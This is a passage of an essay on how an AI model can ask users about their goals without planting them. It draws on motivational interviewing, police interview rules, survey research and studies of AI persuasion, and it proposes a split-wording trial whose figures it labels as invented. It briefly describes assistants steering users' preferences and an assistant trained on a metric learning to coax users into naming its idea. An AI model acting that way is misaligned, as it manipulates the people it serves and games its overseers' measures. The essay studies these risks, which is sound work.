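Health workers also have to help people who haven't made up their minds. Motivational interviewing is a way of counselling people who are unsure about changing a behaviour such as smoking. The counsellor listens sympathetically and draws out "change talk", the person's own reasons for changing. *Motivational Interviewing*, an overview of the method, calls it "more goal-driven and directional" than classic client-centred therapy, because it aims at a definite result, such as giving up smoking. The rules for police interviews don't allow the interviewer to encourage one kind of answer in this way.

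Defenders of motivational interviewing say that the reasons for changing are the patient's own. According to *Training medical students in motivational interviewing using a blended learning approach*, counsellors help patients identify changes that the patients themselves find desirable, rather than trying to convince them to do what the doctor thinks best. Arguing with ambivalent people tends to make them defend the way things are.

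Critics reply that a counsellor who draws out only the reasons for one side may keep people from properly weighing the other. *Using motivational interviewing to facilitate death talk in end-of-life care* considers the common answer that the method must depend on motives people already have, because it often fails even when skilled counsellors use it. The article points out that this conclusion doesn't follow, because some people may resist manipulation while others don't. It is also hard to tell whether a particular patient was manipulated without knowing what they valued beforehand, and nobody knows that about the October user either.

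Motivational interviewing is easiest to defend when people have asked for help with the goal. A smoker who books an appointment to quit smoking knows what the counsellor is hoping for. If the October user had said "I keep meaning to visit my mother and never do", an assistant could reasonably ask what would be good about going. If the user hadn't expressed that goal, the assistant would be choosing it for them.

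Some medical choices have no generally right answer and depend on what the patient prefers. For these, *Motivational interviewing for genetic counseling* recommends that counsellors keep motivational interviewing's empathy and respect but do less to draw out and strengthen the patient's talk of change. They can use a sequence called elicit-provide-elicit, in which they ask what the patient knows and wants to know, give a few key facts the patient lacks, and then ask what the patient thinks of them.

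Patient decision aids suit the same kind of choice. These leaflets, videos or websites set out the options, including waiting or doing nothing where that is sensible. They describe the benefits and harms of each and help patients think about which matter most to them. Designers try to cover the options evenly, so that a patient who decides to wait has learned as much about surgery as one who has the operation. A decision aid for the October user would describe a week at home as fully as a week at the beach.

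The designer of a decision aid still chooses which options and facts to include, so balance doesn't remove all influence. But every patient gets the same leaflet, and doctors and patients' groups can read it and complain. An assistant may write a different comparison for each user, and nobody else will see it.

### A chatbot that asks about values

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) went further and had a chatbot help people put their moral values into words. To gather values that could guide the training of AI models, they recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and politics. Each participant chose one of three difficult messages to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and said what the chatbot should consider in its reply.

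GPT-4 then interviewed them. If someone answered with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asked about choices they had made and what they had focused on at the time. It turned the answers into a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to focus on. People could edit the card until they were satisfied. Asking about past choices is a good idea because the person has something to remember. An assistant could ask the October user about the last week off they were glad they took.

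GPT-4 then wrote stories about people who moved from one participant's value to another's, and participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues combined the answers into a "moral graph", a map of which values people consider wiser in which situations. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair place on the map. They also tended to say they came out with a better idea of what was important to them.

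These figures show that people approved of the result, but not that they held the value before the interview. People who began with slogans felt as well represented as everyone else. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as evidence that their method gets past ideology to what people care about, but perhaps most people will accept a thoughtful, well-written card about themselves. In the survey experiment by Barari and colleagues, people confirmed far more of a chatbot's summaries than human coders judged correct. Letting people edit the card helps, but they may still keep most of the chatbot's wording.

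The stories are a greater concern, because GPT-4 wrote them to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much a convincing story might sway people. A useful test would have been to show some participants the same change in reverse, with the person in the story becoming wiser by giving up the second value for the first.

### Where the two sides part

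Much of the disagreement comes from having different users in mind. Saracay and colleagues are thinking of a beginner who has no opinion about treads, so an explanation can't replace one. The worry about steering is strongest for someone like the tired user, who already had a wish that the question left out. Only recording preferences suits the tired user but doesn't help the beginner. The assistant often can't tell which kind of user it is talking to, but asking an open question first delays a beginner by only a few seconds, while showing examples first may lead a tired user to miss out on the week at home they wanted.

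People also differ in how far they trust the assistant to act in the user's interest. Its examples are much less worrying if it gains nothing from any particular choice and its developers don't reward it for approval. Probably few commercial assistants meet both conditions. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours personalised models but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system's own aims gradually become the user's preferences. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems can't avoid shaping what people want. They propose that developers limit this influence so that preferences change only in ways that people endorse on reflection and that rest on sound information. That seems the right aim, but a company that profits from the change is a poor judge of whether users would endorse it.

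The last disagreement is about whether influence is acceptable if people can see it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests a way of warning users about manipulation, defines AI manipulation as secretly steering someone towards a hidden aim. By that definition, "Beach or city?" isn't manipulation, because the assistant had no hidden aim, yet the tired user still ends up with a holiday they didn't want. Visible influence can also do harm, as the argument over motivational interviewing shows. But if the assistant says it is suggesting the beach because many people want sun in October, the user can at least question that reason, though a tired user may not bother.

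## How could an assistant ask without leading, and how would one test it?

Police interviewing rules protect a person's account of something that has already happened, while an assistant usually helps with something that hasn't. Nobody seems to have tested the rules as a set on an AI assistant, so deciding which ones apply takes some judgement. Of the eight rules that interviewing methods share, three work almost unchanged, four need changes, and one fails if an assistant follows it strictly.

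### Which rules carry over

Assistants can borrow the police practice of planning questions around rival hypotheses. Before asking anything, an assistant can list what "a week off" might mean, such as a trip, a rest at home, a family visit or a chance to paint the kitchen. It should also list the possibility that the user has no preference yet, which police don't need to consider. Like an officer, it shouldn't read the list out, but should use it to check that a user in any of these situations could answer its question truthfully. Someone who wants to paint the kitchen couldn't truthfully answer "Beach or city?", so the assistant would need a different question.

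The ground rules used in interviews with children need adapting for an assistant. Interviewers have children practise saying "I don't know", but few users would do that before booking a train. The assistant can instead build the permission into its question by offering "no preference" and "not sure" as answers. A user who picks "no preference" leaves the choice to the assistant, while one who picks "not sure" is asking for help making it.

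Survey researchers disagree about offering a "don't know" option. Effortmark recommends it to anyone who wants informed opinions. But *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, a literature review, cites many authors who think it makes data less complete and less valid, and finds conflicting studies on whether it makes any difference. One worry is that people who do have a view will choose it because it's easier than answering. A pollster usually can't follow up, but an assistant can respond to "not sure" with an example or an explanation.

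The rule about starting with an open invitation applies to assistants unchanged. The invitation can still build on what the user has already said. One officer quoted by the College of Policing opens with "I know you contacted the police earlier – tell me why?" An assistant could say, "You'd like help with a week off in October. Tell me about it."

Reusing only the person's own words works for follow-up questions but not for the whole conversation. *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025) points out that a chatbot can't write good follow-ups to a thin first answer. Several participants in that study also found that the questions kept returning to points they had already covered. In the survey experiment by Barari and colleagues, follow-ups made answers more specific and better explained, but measures of vocabulary suggested that people added few new ideas. So "tell me more about that"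 brings out detail on what someone has mentioned. It probably does little to bring out what they have forgotten, and it won't get the hiking beginner to mention tread depth if they have never heard of it.

An assistant can't always hold back what it knows, because it sometimes has to mention a serious alternative or a rail strike. But it can hear the user's account before bringing up such things, or anything it remembers from earlier chats, such as the user's week on the coast last year. It shouldn't wait long to mention a fact that rules something out, such as a passport that expires in September.

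An assistant can easily adopt the interviewer's practice of not rewarding answers. It can say "Thanks, that helps" after every answer, but not "Great choice!" after some of them. It can still disagree, and if the user wants to visit an island in October when no ferry runs there, it should tell them about the ferry.

A chat is already a record, but the assistant should also note who raised each idea, because users often won't remember. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people come up with ideas on problems such as plastic in the ocean and then write a sentence about each idea, doing each step sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, people correctly recalled where an idea came from about 92% of the time if they had done both steps alone. If the chatbot had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence themselves, they were right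 only about 38% of the time, worse than guessing between the two possible answers, because they mostly thought the idea was their own.

Each person worked on 40 ideas in one session, so confusion was more likely than it would be for someone planning one holiday. But the October user is in a similar position when the assistant says "beach" and they add the quiet cove and the grilled fish.

When an assistant reads the goal back, it should ask "What should I change or take out?" rather than "Is that right?", because people say yes to almost any summary. The summary should also show which parts came from the assistant. Zheng and colleagues suggest similar cues for recommendations, to show which requirements the assistant has checked and which conclusions rest on assumptions. They warn against just marking a topic as "covered", since people already check less after answering questions.

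### A procedure

Together, these rules suggest the following steps for an assistant:

1. Invite the user to describe what they want, without naming options.
2. Follow up once or twice in the user's own words, then ask whether there is anything else.
3. Accept "no preference" and "not sure" as real answers. Make a choice after the one, and explain or give examples after the other.
4. Only then offer options, including serious ones the user left out. Give each a benefit and a drawback, vary the order between users, and say that these are the assistant's suggestions.
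5. Acknowledge every answer in the same neutral way.
6. Read the goal back, showing what the user raised, what the assistant raised and what is still open.
7. Let the user change any of it, and check again before doing anything that can't be undone.

Balanced options don't seem to annoy people. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study rated such questions about 8 out of 10 for usefulness, and only 17% felt that answering took extra effort. Introducing options late also fits Xia and colleagues' finding that people prefer concrete choices once their wishes are clearer.

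Varying the order of the options probably makes little difference to any one user. *Effects of Response Option Order on Likert-Type Psychometric Properties and Reactions* found ten earlier studies of order on rating scales, and in all but one the average answer moved by less than 0.2 standard deviations. But varying the order has no downside, and it lets researchers measure how much the order matters.

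Labelling options as the assistant's won't stop them from influencing people. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), policy messages moved readers' views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Labelling the messages as AI-written made no significant difference, although nearly everyone believed the labels. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an AI offered one-sided suggestions. Participants' attitudes moved towards the AI's side, and warning them before or afterwards didn't help. Scientific American adds that attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text. A user may therefore reject a suggestion and still like it a little more afterwards, which is a reason to offer only a few options. Labels are still useful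 because they show the user, and anyone who reads the log, where an idea came from.

Developers could build most of this with existing tools. The question tool that Anthropic describes requires at least two options, so the opening invitation would have to be an ordinary message. Developers can add choices such as "Not sure" and "Other" to the list. They can also let users dismiss the questions and type a general reply, which Claude then receives instead of the answers. Getting a model to follow the steps throughout a long conversation may be harder.

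### The October conversation again

The tired user writes "Help me plan a week off in October." This time the assistant replies, "Tell me about the week you have in mind. A few words will do, and it's fine if you haven't decided anything." The user says they are worn out and mostly want to stay at home and sleep late. They add that they haven't seen their mum since spring.

The assistant writes, "You said you haven't seen your mum since spring. Tell me more about that." It doesn't ask when the user will visit her, because they haven't said they want to, and she could come to them. The user says she lives two hours away by train, and that they'd like to go for a couple of nights but not the whole week. The assistant asks whether they would like anything else from the week, and they can't think of anything. It then asks which week in October, and they say the second.

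The assistant adds its own ideas only at this point. It says that these are its suggestions and that the user can ignore them all. The user could keep the other days for home, as they said, which is cheap and restful, though chores may take up some of the time. They could spend two or three nights by the sea, where it may still be warm, but they would have to pack and travel. Or they could stay longer with their mum, which would mean more time together and less time alone. They can also answer "no preference" or "not sure". The user chooses home, but says that a day by the sea might be nice.

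The assistant reads the goal back without praising it: "In the second week of October, you want to stay at home, sleep late and spend two nights with your mum. I suggested a day by the sea, which you said might be nice. You haven't decided which nights you'll spend at your mum's. What should I change or take out?" The user takes out the sea trip because they would rather see how they feel on the day, and chooses Friday and Saturday for the visit. The assistant finds a refundable train ticket and leaves the other days empty.

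The other two users would have shorter conversations. The one who has been looking at pictures of the Algarve says so in the first reply, and the assistant can go almost straight to dates and prices. Offering alternatives to someone with such a clear wish would mostly waste their time. The user with leave to use up replies "no idea", so the assistant immediately describes a few quite different weeks, including one at home. The user likes the idea of sun, and keeps it when the summary lists it as the assistant's idea.

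An invented conversation can't show that the procedure works, of course. A real user might have typed "dunno, somewhere nice?" and left.

### What it costs

The tired user had to send six replies instead of one word, and some people won't do that. SurveyMonkey's *Tips for increasing survey completion rates*, which draws on more than 25,000 surveys, reports that 89% of people finished on average when the first question was multiple-choice, compared with 83% when it was open. The completion rate was 88% for surveys with one open question and 78% for those with ten. SurveyMonkey therefore advises against starting with an open question, which is the opposite of the police rule. The questions weren't assigned at random, so the surveys may have differed in other ways too.

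People also skip open questions. According to Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates*, about 18% of people in its online panel leave an open question blank on average, compared with 1% to 2% for closed questions. The rate varies widely by question. Only 3% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic gave no answer when asked whom they wanted as the party's 2020 presidential candidate, but 52% of respondents gave none when asked what other measures would reduce racial inequality. People skip most when they have to work out an answer on the spot, and they skip more on phones.

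Geer (1988), in *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, reports more reassuring results. Almost everyone in the political surveys he examined answered the open questions, and the few who didn't seemed uninterested in the subject rather than unable to answer.

Someone who has asked for help with a holiday has more reason to reply than someone filling in a survey, so fewer people would probably skip an assistant's open question. But the people most likely to skip it may be those with no ready answer, and they are also the ones a list would influence most. The opening question should therefore be easy. "Tell me about the week you have in mind" is easier to answer than "What are your priorities?" Saying that a few words will do may also help, because Pew's panelists skipped questions less often when asked for a single word.

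In the experiment by Barari and colleagues, follow-ups also lengthened the average interview from three minutes to six. They made people 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to drop out at the first question, but not at later ones. People who finished were slightly less satisfied.

Open answers can also be vague. "Mostly sleep" doesn't tell an assistant what to book, so it has to interpret the answer and may bring its own ideas back in. Sometimes a vague answer is accurate, and a week at home doesn't need a timetable. When the assistant needs a precise detail, it should ask only for that detail.

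### When to ask a closed question

A closed question is fine when little depends on the answer or the user can easily undo it, as with "Aisle or window?" for a train seat or "PDF or Word?" for a file. It is also fine when the options cover every possibility, even if a lot is at stake. For example, before making a payment, the assistant should ask "Shall I pay the £140 now?" and wait for a yes or no.

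A list of options can seem complete when it isn't. "Delete these 43 files?" gives no option to a user who wants to delete only 40 of them. "Train or car?", put to someone planning to visit their mother, omits the possibility that the mother could travel instead. If a choice is important and hard to reverse, the assistant should start with a closed question only when it is sure that the question covers every option.

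Narrow questions also work well for facts that the user knows. *Asking What Matters* found that programmers could best answer questions that were specific, limited in scope, based on evidence and easy to act on. A small model trained to ask such questions matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. The answer to "Which version crashes?" already exists before the assistant asks, so the assistant gains little by asking indirectly.

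By these standards, "Beach or city?" is a bad opening question, but it would be a good one later in the conversation, once the person has said they want to go away and can't decide where.

### A split-wording trial

Suppose researchers randomly divide 400 people who have asked an assistant for help with a week off into two equal groups. The assistant asks the first group, "What would you like from the week?" It asks the second group to choose from a list that includes "time by the sea", "something else", "no preference" and "not sure". In the first group, 24 people (12%) mention the sea. In the second, 62 people (31%) choose it.

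The difference is 19 percentage points. Its 95% interval comes from the usual formula for two proportions:

Margin = 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 200 + 0.31 × 0.69 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.08

The interval therefore runs from about 11 to 27 points, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

Two decisions could easily distort it. Researchers have to settle in advance whether "somewhere sunny" counts as the sea, and they have to count everyone they assigned, including people who didn't answer. If 36 people in the open group skipped the question (Pew's average rate) and the researchers left them out, the 12% would become 15% and the gap would shrink to 16 points without any change in what people wanted.

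The 19 points correspond to 38 extra people choosing the sea in the list group. Some may have already wanted it but needed reminding, or not bothered to type it. Others may have formed a liking for it on the spot, as the user with leave to use up did, clicked on it to get to the next screen, or accepted a suggestion they will later regret. The trial would give the same result for any mix of these, so it can't separate reminding from planting.

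### Reminded or planted?

Three further measures would help. The first is to ask everyone the open question again a week later. People who only clicked will often have forgotten the sea by then, while many who were glad of the reminder will mention it unprompted. But even a goal that people still mention after a week may have been planted.

The researchers can then show people the full range of plans and explain how the goal arose. Such explanations can work well for planted memories. *Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) followed 123 people from the Irish study in which researchers tried to plant a memory of getting lost in a shopping centre. By the end of the interviews, 52% believed it had happened without remembering it. This fell to 6.8% once the interviewer explained that the researchers had made the story up, then was 8% three days later. The share who said they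 remembered the event fell more slowly, from 13.8% to 11% and then 6%.

But nobody can tell a user that their wish to go to the sea is false. A closer model for an assistant is an earlier experiment by Oeberst and colleagues, described by Greene and colleagues. Interviewers reminded people that memories can come from photographs or family stories, and explained how people reconstruct the past. Among people who had been through highly suggestive interviews, false memories fell from 56% to 23%, though many still accepted that the event had happened. But warnings had no effect in the experiments with one-sided writing suggestions. A specific explanation, such as "I mentioned the sea before you did", might work better than a general warning about bias, but that needs testing.

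Some people will drop any idea when somebody questions it, so the researchers should also tell people in the open group who thought of the sea themselves how that goal arose. The share who then drop it gives a baseline.

The last measure is which plan, if any, people will spend money on. Researchers could give everyone £40 to keep or put towards any of the plans, including a train ticket to see family. One person's decision is weak evidence of what they want, since they may be short of money, but random assignment makes the two groups about equally well off on average.

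The results might look like this:

| Measure | Open group | List group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named or chose the sea at first | 12% | 31% | 19 points |
| Named it a week later, when asked openly | 11% | 20% | 9 points |
| Still wanted it after the explanation | 13% | 18% | 5 points |
| Put the £40 towards it | 8% | 11% | 3 points |

In these invented figures, about 10 of the 19 points disappear within a week, probably mostly because they were shallow clicks. Another 4 disappear once people see the alternatives and learn where the idea came from, which is closer to planting. The last 5 look like useful reminders or new preferences that people were happy to keep. But with 200 people per group, the interval around those 5 points runs from about −2 to 12. The researchers would need about 800 people per group to have a four in five chance of detecting a gap that small.

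A third group could also go through the whole procedure, with an open invitation first and options later. The procedure would succeed if more people ended up with goals they kept after the explanation and fewer with goals they dropped. Fewer people mentioning the sea wouldn't be enough, since an assistant could achieve that by giving no reminders at all.

### What conversation logs can show

Such trials are slow, so a company will also want measures it can calculate from ordinary conversations. The most obvious is the share of final goals that the assistant mentioned first. In the original October conversation, the assistant was first to mention both the trip and the beach. In the replayed one, everything left in the final plan came from the user.

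| Measure | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of final goals the assistant mentioned first | How much of the plan began with the assistant | Counts a welcome reminder the same as a planted goal |
| How much more often users choose an option when it comes first | The effect of position, if the order is random | Misses every other kind of influence |
| How often users choose "not sure" or "no preference" | Whether people use the way out | Some may just be in a hurry |
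| Share of summaries that users correct | Whether people check what the assistant reads back | Few corrections may mean good summaries or careless users |
| Changes and free cancellations later | Whether goals last | Plans change for many reasons |

First mentions are also hard to count. If the user says "somewhere warm" and the assistant replies "a beach holiday", it is unclear who first suggested the beach. If the assistant asks "Where would you like to go?" and the user says "the coast", the coast counts as the user's idea, although the assistant had assumed that the user wanted to travel. A language model would have to make most of these judgements, and it would get some wrong, as one did when labelling ChatGPT's attempts to steer conversations.

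The right share also differs from user to user. The user with leave to use up is happy with a plan that came almost entirely from the assistant. A beginner buying boots should also have a high share. The figure is therefore more useful for comparing two versions of an assistant on similar requests than for judging a single conversation.

If developers trained an assistant to lower the share, it could learn to withhold useful alternatives. It could also coax users into saying the word first, perhaps by asking where they would go for sand and warm water. Developers should therefore use the measure to find conversations worth reading, not as a reward in training.

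Asking users whose idea it was wouldn't solve the problem. In the study by Zindulka and colleagues, people were often wrong about where ideas came from and overestimated how often they were right. A log is a more reliable record of what each side said, but it starts with the user's first message, so it can't show that someone had already spent a month looking at pictures of the Algarve.
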